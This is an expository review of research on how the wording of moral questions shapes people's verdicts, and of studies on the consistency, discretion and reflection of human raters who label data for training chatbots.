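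Philosophers may really think differently about themselves, but small samples can also produce reversals like this by chance. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann report a larger preregistered experiment with moral philosophers and laypeople. They conclude that asking about "you" rather than another person probably makes no difference in either group, and they mention another failed replication. Replacing "the user" with "you" is therefore unlikely to change much on its own.

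### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

Asking people what they would do instead of what is acceptable seems to change their answers more than switching between first and third person. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), Tassy, Oullier and colleagues gave 240 students in France 15 dilemmas about harming someone to benefit others. After each one, the students answered both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" They called the harm acceptable 43% of the time and said they would do it 51% of the time, so they sometimes said they would do things they had just called unacceptable.

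Imagining a relative as the victim changed what students said they would do more than what they called acceptable. When the victim was a stranger, students called the harm acceptable 50% of the time and said they would do it 58% of the time. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, the figures were 38% and 30%.

Answers to "Would you?" depend partly on things that have little to do with a person's moral opinion. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said both whether they would sacrifice someone and whether doing so was acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling for others, more often said they would do it, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that people were also more willing to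 say they would sacrifice a patient when the described action was plausible, although plausibility didn't change their moral judgments.

If a developer asked raters "Would you have read his messages?", the answers would reflect jealousy, nerve and the chance of getting caught. A rater could answer yes and still think that reading them is wrong.

### Imagining oneself as the one who gets hurt

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked people what a driverless car should do if it must kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger. Participants imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. The table shows how often they chose to sacrifice the pedestrian in an online study of 609 people and in a laboratory experiment that varied the numbers of pedestrians and passengers.

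| Imagined position | Online study | Laboratory, with time to think |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 23% | 43% |
| Observer | 31% | 50% |
| Passenger | 32% | 58% |

People tended to protect whoever they imagined being. But in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most online participants who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. This was not true in the laboratory, where the 128 participants answered from all three positions in turn and may have guessed that their answers were supposed to differ.

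In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people similar accidents in virtual reality. The viewpoint clearly changed verdicts only when the car had to hit pedestrians or veer towards a cliff. Passengers were less willing than the others to accept veering towards the cliff. When the choice was between two groups of pedestrians, participants did not noticeably favour their own group. People may feel entitled to protect themselves from a car but not at the expense of someone else on foot. The experiment could also have missed smaller differences, since it divided the participants among eight conditions.

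Viewpoint also affected confidence. Most participants preferred endangering a larger number of adults to endangering children. Among these participants, observers rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, while people in the pedestrians' position rated theirs at 56 to 59. Kallioinen and colleagues find this striking because people often regard the uninvolved observer as objective. Raters are nearly always observers, so asking them to imagine being involved in the case might make them more confident in their verdicts without changing them.

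In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published the best-known example of people approving a rule they would not choose for themselves. In one of their surveys, 76% of participants said it was more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the government required it to sacrifice its passengers for the greater good.

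The participants may have approved of the rule partly for show, but they may also have been sincere. Someone can honestly support a tax without wanting to be the only person who pays it. The question about buying a car brings in self-interest, which Rawls wanted to keep out of considered judgments. In the apology case, a rater who imagines being the user has an interest in getting help, and one who imagines being the partner may want to see the user told off. First-person wording can therefore replace a rater's concern for her image with concern for her own advantage.

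People who imagine a benefit don't necessarily judge as they would if they received it, though. *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020) describes an experiment in which a university librarian either collected students' fines for overdue books or broke the rules and waived them. Students who escaped a fine judged her decision more moral than students who had to pay. Other people, who only imagined escaping a fine, judged her more harshly than the students who really had. This comparison was between two separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the result holds, a rater who imagines needing help with an apology may still judge more harshly than a user who actually needs it.

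### What people say and what they do

In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real and imagined choices about another person's pain. Participants could give up some of £20 to spare someone electric shocks. Those who faced the real choice kept much more of the money than those who imagined it said they would. When the researchers described the real situation to the imagining participants in more detail, the gap narrowed, so part of it came from missing information.

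These people may have thought it wrong to keep the money and given in to temptation, so we can't conclude that they secretly believed in keeping it. Bocian and colleagues describe a related gap in research by Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, who asked people to consider others' perspectives before dividing resources. People then said a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but took a larger one.

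Temptation can't explain every gap between what people say they would do and what they do. In a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets, participants saw five mice in one cage and one in another. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of those who faced the real decision, 84% pressed the button, but only 66% of a separate group said they would press it in the same situation. Participants' answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict who pressed. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied that such dilemmas are less useful for predicting behaviour than for studying how people think, which is what researchers mainly use them for.

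Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, had already run a version in which human victims stood to lose money. They held a quiz at the University of Leicester with 202 participants. Once six players had each won £10, the organisers announced that five of them were about to lose it. Some participants could press a button to save the five players' winnings, but another player would then lose £10. Their decision did not affect their own earnings.

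About 78% of the people with the button pressed it. About 57% of the observers who took a side said the person should press it. Yet both groups, on average, rated pressing it as slightly more wrong than right. Gold and colleagues suggest that some participants may have pressed it despite believing they shouldn't, or that having the power to decide changed what they believed. People may also have practical reasons for doing something they consider slightly wrong. *Virtual Morality*, a virtual reality study, also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they had to act than when they gave a judgment.

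None of these people gained money by acting, so the gap needs another explanation. Someone who has a button and a deadline may feel pressure to do something. What people say could also be performative, since Rom and Conway found that people expect to seem warmer if they refuse to harm anyone. The experiments can't separate these possibilities, but they do show that a researcher can't assume the deed reveals the true opinion and the words distort it.

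Judgments about what other people should do can also change when the stakes are real. In a separate experiment, Gold and colleagues presented the same choice to nearly 800 people as part of an imaginary game show, with prizes of £10 or £200,000. These participants were more inclined to say that an audience member should press the button than that a contestant should. Observers of the real quiz were more inclined to say that a contestant should, although the evidence for each difference was modest.

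Choices about money are therefore an imperfect check on a rater's verdicts, since she may keep the money because it tempts her or give it up to look good. A cleaner test would be to tell her that a real user will receive the reply she picks. Her pay would be the same whichever she picked, but her choice would affect someone. The developer would still have to keep the choice anonymous and check both replies for safety before sending either.

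### Asking about other people instead

To reduce social desirability bias, survey researchers often ask people what others do or think, rather than about themselves. The rationale for this method, called *indirect questioning*, is that people draw on their own opinions when they describe other people's, and feel less embarrassed about it. In three studies published in 1993, Robert Fisher found that it reduced the bias on topics where one answer looked better than another, but made no significant difference on neutral topics. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* also notes that people find it less confronting to say what someone else should do, but it still uses first-person scenarios in its own test of moral reasoning.

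Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) showed why asking about others can help. Before a charity sale of daffodils at Cornell University, 83% of the students they asked said they would buy at least one, but the students predicted that only 56% of their peers would. Afterwards, 43% reported buying one. The students' predictions about their peers were much closer to their own behavior than their predictions about themselves were.

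But a rater's guess about other people may reflect her opinion of them rather than her own views. A student who says that half her classmates won't buy a flower may not intend to buy one herself, or she may just have a low opinion of her classmates. Epley and Dunning could compare the guesses with actual sales, but a developer has no equivalent data on private moral opinions.

Fisher's results conflict less with the case for first-person framing than they seem to, because the answer that makes the respondent look good differs between the two settings. In a typical survey on a sensitive topic, people have to admit something about themselves, and asking about others spares them that. In the apology case, the rater is already judging someone else and can look principled by condemning that person. If the question puts the rater in the user's place, a harsh judgment also applies to the rater.

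An indirect question could still help if it attributed both the act and the verdict to other people. The developer might ask, "Which reply would most people like you want the user to get?" A rater could then choose the helpful reply without appearing to approve of snooping. Her answer would be a guess, though, and she may be wrong about people like her. Raters already make similar predictions under the Bayesian truth serum.

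### When "you" softens a verdict and when it flatters

First-person wording should reduce moralising most when the question assumes the rater has already done wrong. If the question says "You have read your partner's messages and you regret it", the rater can't claim she would never do such a thing and can only say how she would want others to treat her. But if the question asks whether she would read them, she can give herself credit by saying no.

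| Question | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| "Was she wrong to read his messages?" | Condemning her is easy and looks principled |
| "Would you have read his messages?" | Saying no is easy and flattering |
| "You read his messages and regret it. Which reply would you want?" | Self-interest favours the helpful reply |
| "Your partner read your messages. Which reply should he get?" | Hurt or anger favours the scolding reply |

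In an experiment in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated self-sacrifice above sacrificing someone else (4.44 against 3.47) when the dilemma put them in the position of the person acting, but rated the two about equally when they read about a third person. This fits the idea that people flatter themselves when they imagine acting nobly. Another possible explanation is that the first-person version made the harm more vivid, so sacrificing another person seemed worse.

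People would have less reason to give noble answers if they expected others to doubt their sincerity. Law, Wylie and colleagues tested such expectations in four preregistered experiments with 2,511 participants (*People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*). In the first three, some participants imagined doing a good deed in public and predicted how observers would judge them, while other participants judged someone else for a similar deed. Two of these experiments asked about motives, and in both, those imagining their own deed expected to be seen as more principled and less concerned with reputation than the other participants judged someone else to be. They also expected more trust, but did not consistently expect observers to judge the deed itself as better.

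A rater who says she would never read her partner's messages may expect others to believe her, even if she would doubt the same claim from a stranger. This expectation probably encourages raters to flatter themselves, especially when someone will see their answers.

In the fourth experiment, the same participants judged themselves and others side by side, and the difference disappeared. A developer could borrow this design by asking each rater which reply she would want for herself and which one a stranger in the same position should get. If she wants help for herself and a scolding for the stranger, she will at least see the inconsistency. Law and colleagues studied expectations about good deeds, so we can only guess whether the design would work for judgments of bad ones. The rater might also match her answers just to look consistent.

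A milder first-person verdict isn't necessarily a more reflective one. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) let participants assign themselves a short, easy task and leave a long, tedious one to someone else. Those who did this judged their own behaviour as fairer than other participants judged the same behaviour in a stranger. But when they had to remember a string of digits while judging, they were as hard on themselves as observers were on the stranger, apparently because making excuses takes some thought. A rater who imagines being the snooper could therefore reach a mild verdict by rationalising, and her harsher first reaction might be the more impartial one.

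### Questions from behind a veil

The third and fourth questions in the table influence raters in opposite directions. A developer could instead ask the rater to choose without knowing which person she will be. Rawls used this idea, the *veil of ignorance*, to argue about the basic rules of a just society. In the apology case, the developer might ask, "If you were equally likely to be the user or her partner, which reply would you want the chatbot to give?"

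Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested veil-of-ignorance questions in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, published in 2019. In one dilemma, a hospital could save nine earthquake victims by taking oxygen from a patient already there. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people, so that saving the nine would give them a 90% chance of survival, compared with 10% otherwise. When later asked the ordinary moral question, they favoured saving the nine more often than participants who had not considered the veil question.

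The veil of ignorance had similar effects on judgments about a policy for driverless cars and on a real donation, where more participants chose the more effective of two charities. Ordinary perspective-taking did not explain the results, so imagining an equal chance of being each person seems to affect judgments differently from imagining one person's feelings.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the veil reduces self-interest. In two studies published in 2021, 414 and 1,276 people decided whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger or an older patient. Older participants tended to oppose giving priority to the young, but they tended to support it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age.

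Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied the veil of ignorance to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants, published in 2023. Participants belonged to groups whose members had unequal prospects of earning money, and they chose whether an AI assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off member or of increasing the group's total. Those who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often, and mentioned fairness more often when explaining why. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the choice.

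The participants then learned their positions and chose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original principle, even when changing it would have earned them more, which makes this unusually good evidence for a way of asking moral questions. But some participants may have kept their first answer only to avoid seeming inconsistent, and the second choice came soon after the first, so the result is weak evidence that they would still agree with that answer weeks later.

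The two research groups' results also point to different principles. The veil shifted people's choices towards the greatest total benefit in Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, but towards helping the worst-off in Weidinger and colleagues' games. These results needn't conflict, since the choices were different, but philosophers have long disagreed about what the veil implies. The economist John Harsanyi gave people an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they should maximise average welfare. Rawls gave them no probabilities and argued that they should protect the worst-off. A developer who writes "equally likely" into the question has therefore adopted the assumption behind Harsanyi's answer.

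The developer also has to decide which people a rater behind the veil could turn out to be. Suppose the helpful reply is worth 6 points more than the scolding one to the user and 2 points less to her partner. A rater who is equally likely to be either expects to gain (6 − 2) / 2, or 2 points, from the helpful reply. But the rater might also be a third person, whose partner will snoop on him next year because chatbots respond to snooping with understanding. If the helpful reply is worth 7 points less to him, the expected result is (6 − 2 − 7) / 3, or −1, and the scolding reply is better. These numbers are invented, but raters would have to make a similar estimate, and the wording of the question would determine whether they thought of the third person at all.

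A more basic objection is that the veil replaces a moral question with one about risks to the rater's own welfare. A rater may believe that reading someone's messages is wrong even if that person never finds out and nobody suffers. If she asks only what she would want as the user or the partner, it is not obvious how that belief would affect her answer. The veil is therefore better suited to deciding how a chatbot should treat people with competing interests than to finding out whether raters think an act is wrong.

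## Studies of raters who produce data for AI systems

Most of the experiments so far tested students or survey participants on runaway trains, unfair offers and criminal sentences. Fewer researchers have examined the ratings used to train AI systems, where a shared fault can spread widely. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that developers train reward models on millions of human judgments, and that these models can pick up unintended biases and quirks of the labelling process along with what raters want.

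### Ratings that change when the question does not

Training a chatbot on raters' choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine raters' answers but have rarely checked whether the answers express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale.

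| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Scores one rater gave the same reply | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
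| Measurement artefact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real opinion, perhaps not fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater scored an identical reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably have an opinion about.

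They propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat a question later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order in which the options appear, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. The existing datasets allowed them to try the first two.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage comes from only three pairs of prompts, so other wordings might produce a much higher or lower figure.

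Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract attributes a shift of about 13 points to filtering, but the detailed results give that number as the gap between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

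Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

### Why a steady performance passes

The consistent raters in PluriHarms were harsher, which should worry a developer who wants to reduce moralising. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings lean towards permissiveness, but the upper limit of the scale could also explain the difference. If a rater gives every prompt at least 90, her ratings can never differ by 15 points, while those of a rater who uses the middle of the scale easily can. The ratings of someone who gives every prompt less than 10 can't differ by that much either, but there will be few such raters if most of the prompts are troubling.

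Suppose one rater gives 95 to every request from someone who has snooped on a partner, without paying attention to the request itself. Another rater, who does pay attention, gives 40 to a request for help with an apology and 60 to a reworded version, because the new wording makes her wonder whether the user is really sorry. The filter keeps the first rater and may drop the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their four tests miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. The tests would also miss a rater who always gives the answer that looks principled. To detect her, a researcher has to change something that matters to a rater who is performing but not to a sincere one, such as who will see the answer, and none of the tests does this.

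### The same kidney, days later

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated moral questions on purpose in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people supplied enough answers to analyse, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

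People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12–14% of the time on the three that divided the group. The abstract gives 10–18% for controversial pairs across both studies. These percentages understate how often people change their answers, because they compare each answer with the person's most common one. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice.

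Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On all three divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. For one pair, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had about equal claims. After each choice, participants saw a window showing which patient was about to get the kidney, and could continue or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, so a simple "Are you sure?" may do little to make raters reconsider. But every participant saw the window, so we don't know whether they would have chosen differently without it.

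Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. On average, the models agreed on 80–83% of all possible pairs of patients, depending on the type of model. Even models of simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs, because each model had only 60 choices to learn from. Changes in people's choices therefore seem to account for about 7–9 percentage points of the disagreement.

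Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6–20% of their answers, depending on the pair, and changed more on harder pairs. The figure for ordinary raters may be higher, because the analysis covers only those of the 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and came back at least twice.

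The researchers grouped people by whether their answers were stable and whether their priorities, inferred from all their choices, were stable. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, although that model was worse at predicting every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse the more choices people had made since training.

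These results give some reason to weight stable raters more heavily, but those raters also tended to use fewer of the eight facts about each patient, and they relied more on their favourite facts as the sessions went on. Someone who always chooses the patient with more children is stable but ignores the other seven facts, which falls well short of the careful attention to the case that Rawls requires. Keswani and colleagues note that people may have simplified because they were tired or because they had worked out what matters to them, and that we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

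Ignoring unstable answers may not improve predictions. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) reports that models of each individual's kidney allocation choices outperformed models built on stable preferences.

### Judging the facts and judging the person

A developer might try to keep raters' moral opinions out of the data by asking only about facts and then applying a rule to reach the verdict. In the apology case, raters would say whether the user read private messages, whether she had permission and whether she hid it. If they said she read the messages without permission, the developer would treat that as grounds for a scolding.

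*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with four invented policies on office dress, school meals, dogs in a building, and comments on an online forum. Each policy banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

One group of raters said whether each of three features was present in a picture or comment, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if the rater found any of them. The other group saw the rule, said whether the picture or comment broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers used 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule, and 20 raters in each group judged each one.

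Raters who knew they were applying a rule found fewer violations than those who did not. The difference averaged less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals whose features raters disagreed about.

Part of the gap may arise because false reports accumulate across features. If raters wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, about 14% of items with none of the features will have at least one false report. But raters who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the others did. This comparison is imperfect, because a rater who has just said that a meal is acceptable has little reason to mark it as sugary. Telling the facts-only group what the judgments were for didn't close the gap.

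Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgment, because a mistaken verdict could harm someone, while a factual mistake only describes the world inaccurately.

Models trained on the factual answers applied the same harsher standard, predicting violations where people judging directly found none. Training on these answers reduced accuracy about as much as putting random errors into 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For forum comments, using direct verdicts improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

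These raters were more lenient when a question asked for a verdict, whereas people who condemn for show should be harsher. But the rules covered mundane matters, and a rater gains little moral credit by saying that a sandwich breaks one. Balagopalan and colleagues also define accuracy as agreement with direct verdicts, so the experiment can't show which set of answers people would hold on reflection. It does give developers a reason to be careful with checklists, because a score that adds up separate answers about a reply may be harsher or milder than the same raters' opinion of the whole reply.

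In a further check, it made no significant difference whether raters identified the relevant facts before or after giving a verdict. This is slight evidence against the idea that raters decide more carefully if they state their reasons first, but a dress code gives raters much less to think about than a moral conflict does.

### The latitude that guidelines leave

Guidelines for raters usually contain several principles, which often conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term *discretion* for the freedom this gives raters to decide which reply is better. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate, and raters should favour replies that are accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety. No reply is best on all three, so each rater has to decide which principle matters most, and the recorded choice doesn't show how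 the rater decided.

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Other courts can review and correct a judge's ruling, but a developer can build a rater's choice into a model that repeats it in millions of conversations. The researchers measured discretion in two public datasets of safety ratings and concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

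The word "arbitrarily" may be unfair to some of these raters, since someone who chooses against the listed principles may be careless or may have noticed something the list leaves out. For example, if a guide mentioned only respect for privacy and discouraging wrongdoing, a rater who chose to help the apologising user would seem to be ignoring the guide.

A developer could ask raters why they chose as they did instead of adding more principles to the guide. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments on 500 short moral cases, with three raters per case. For the everyday cases, raters who judged an act wrong also selected the principles it violated from a list of ten that included harm, honesty, justice and respect.

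Raters agreed on 88% of verdicts but much less on the principles behind them. The researchers measured overlap in principles by dividing the number that both raters chose by the number that either chose. If one rater selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday cases and 0.27 for cases about duties and excuses. Raters are more likely to agree by chance when choosing between two verdicts than when choosing among ten principles, so comparing these averages with 88% exaggerates the difference, but raters clearly reached the same verdicts on different grounds.

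The three strongest language models in the study agreed with the majority of raters about as often as raters agreed with each other. Yet in the everyday cases, the principles that people and models selected overlapped by only 0.35. A developer who checked only the verdicts would miss this difference and might be surprised by a new case in which those principles led to different verdicts.

The principles raters state are also limited evidence of why they chose a reply. Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its answer, and the same is true of people. A rater who chose the scolding reply to look good can easily select "respect" from a list as the reason.

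### Raters who examine their own position

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked raters to look for the sources of their own judgments, a method they call *reflexive annotating*. Thirty paid participants recruited through the website Prolific listed their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and considered how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. Finally, they reread both, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained how their identity and experience had shaped their reactions.

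Some participants changed their minds. One woman had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. Others recognised what they didn't know, such as what life is like with a disability. These second thoughts appear in written comments. The study had no group that simply read the advertisements twice, so rereading might have had the same effect without the questions about identity.

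The method may also encourage performative answers. The researchers deliberately filled both texts with cues about gender discrimination, and a participant who has just answered questions about her identity can guess what kind of remark they hope to read. One of the five people interviewed afterward said it was more comfortable to share personal details alone at a computer. Another had hesitated until she was reassured that the platform wouldn't pass on her data.

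Some people found the work painful because it reminded them of discrimination they had experienced or made them feel guilty about advantages they had enjoyed. Some wrote only a word or two, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a decision not to invest more emotion or effort, though a rater in a hurry would also write very little.

Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each rating cost about £2.40. A million such ratings would cost £2.4 million. Regular raters would do the introductory steps only once, which would reduce the price, but the method still seems better suited to a small number of important cases than to everyday rating.

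### Criteria from the public

*CoVal*, OpenAI's public survey, collected reasons on a larger scale. After Hitzig and colleagues removed unclear and irrelevant contributions, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

Participants ranked the replies to each prompt before rating and writing criteria, so they already had a choice to defend. The criteria for one prompt could only influence their rankings for later prompts. Everyone did both tasks, so the data can't show whether thinking about criteria changes people's rankings.

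The criteria predicted the crowd's preferences better than an individual's. In the follow-up study, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons and individual choices in just over 60%. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each person, but not a wish to look good that most participants share.

The scoring formula for the full dataset can give one participant a lot of influence. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If one person writes "The reply should condemn snooping" and rates it 10, it counts for 10 points. A supplied criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average also counts for 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A single performative participant can therefore affect a prompt's scoring as much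 as 16 others who moderately support something else. The shortened lists of criteria reduce this risk, but Hitzig and colleagues say these lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants.

Participants had limited power over the result, so a person who asked for a stern chatbot may never have to use one. OpenAI says it adopted some of the changes to its Model Spec that the public input suggested, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

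### Five students and a map of possible answers

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much slower way to form an opinion about a chatbot's replies. Five computer science graduate students each chose a difficult request from the *CoVal* data. They spent about ten minutes ranking its four replies and wrote a short specification of how an assistant should answer. They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a branching map of possible answers generated by an AI system. Each branch represented a decision, such as how to interpret the request or what to assume about the user. The students marked paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, then revised their specifications.

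| Request | Ideal answer after ranking | After exploring the map |
|---|---|---|
| Why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries | Say that they promote a harmful beauty standard, without lecturing | Explain the history and the market, and ask what the user wants to explore |
| Polish an essay calling colonisation a blessing for indigenous people | Refuse, correct the history and offer a balanced account | The same, with attention to how people could misuse the essay |
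| Write a blog title about curing cancer with cow urine | Warn that the evidence is inconclusive and acknowledge the user's faith | The same, but also defer to doctors, ask about the user's situation and assume less |
| Say in 100 words whether homosexuality is a sin | Ask which religious tradition the user means | Either ask, or give a neutral overview |
| How to cheat in an exam | Refuse and state the consequences | Refuse, but also ask why and offer help to do well honestly |

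The answers about skin-whitening products and cheating changed as one would expect if people moralise less after reflection. The student with the skin-whitening request first wanted to address the harm as fast as possible, but later preferred to give "agency back to the user". Reflection can also leave a strict verdict in place with better reasons behind it. The student with the colonisation essay considered allowing the request as a class exercise, then returned to refusing because others could exploit the exception.

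No comparison group spent the extra 35 minutes rereading the four replies or just thinking. The students may have changed their specifications because of the map, the extra time, or the researchers' question about whether their views had changed. They were also thinking aloud during a recorded session, so they had an audience. An AI system had drawn the map, and its choice of branches could have steered them.

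Three students became more confident in their views and two became less confident. One of the two said that greater clarity had made her less sure. Rawls would have excluded her verdict because she was hesitant, although she had probably thought about the request more carefully than most paid raters could.

### Choosing the wiser value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built reflection into the questions themselves. Their process works as follows:

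1. A participant reads a request to a chatbot, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
2. Another chatbot interviews the participant about what matters in answering it. It turns the response into a *values card*, which describes what a good adviser would pay attention to.
3. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.

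The researchers combine these comparisons into a network they call a *moral graph*, which ranks highest the values that people consider wisest. The interviews are meant to elicit more than slogans such as "pro-choice" or "tradition". A card might list as a criterion whether the reply helps the girl make her own decision, or whether it helps her find someone in her life with more experience. People who disagree about abortion might accept both criteria.

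According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, OpenAI funded the trial, which used three divisive requests and a representative sample of 500 Americans. Of these, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if other people's values had ranked above their own. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled the women as experts. This fits Rawls's view that judges should understand the interests at stake.

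People can be happy with a process that hasn't made them reflect. The chatbot might turn a person's hasty remark into a thoughtful-sounding card, which the person then gladly accepts. Asking which value is "wiser" also invites people to choose whatever sounds wise. To check for these problems, researchers could interview the same people again a few weeks later, using a different chatbot, and see whether they produce and prefer similar cards.

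Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the moral graph for later work, so their trial cannot show whether such training would make a chatbot behave better. An interview also takes much longer than a click, so a developer would probably use interviews to settle general guidance for a type of request, not to choose between individual replies.

### Techniques without a randomized trial

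None of the studies described here tested the effect of anonymity, a forced delay, written reasons, the Bayesian truth serum, group discussion or first-person wording on moral verdicts by randomly assigning people who were rating AI outputs. In the closest experiments, Balagopalan and colleagues varied whether raters judged facts or violations, and Weidinger and colleagues applied the veil of ignorance to people's choice of a principle for an AI assistant to follow, not to ratings of its replies.

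A developer could test anonymity, delay and reasons in a single experiment by randomly deciding whether each rater gets each technique, independently of the other two. Half of the raters would be anonymous, half would have to wait and half would have to write reasons, so every rater would contribute to all three comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) of each technique would require about 780 raters. Testing each technique on its own group against a shared control group would require about 1,560.

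The smaller number of raters would not be enough to show whether the techniques interfere with one another, for example whether written reasons encourage performative judgments only when a reviewer can see who wrote the reasons. Detecting an equally small difference of that kind would take about four times as many raters.

All the raters could later choose between replies again, privately and knowing that a real user would receive the reply they picked. The developer could then see which conditions had produced verdicts that matched those choices.

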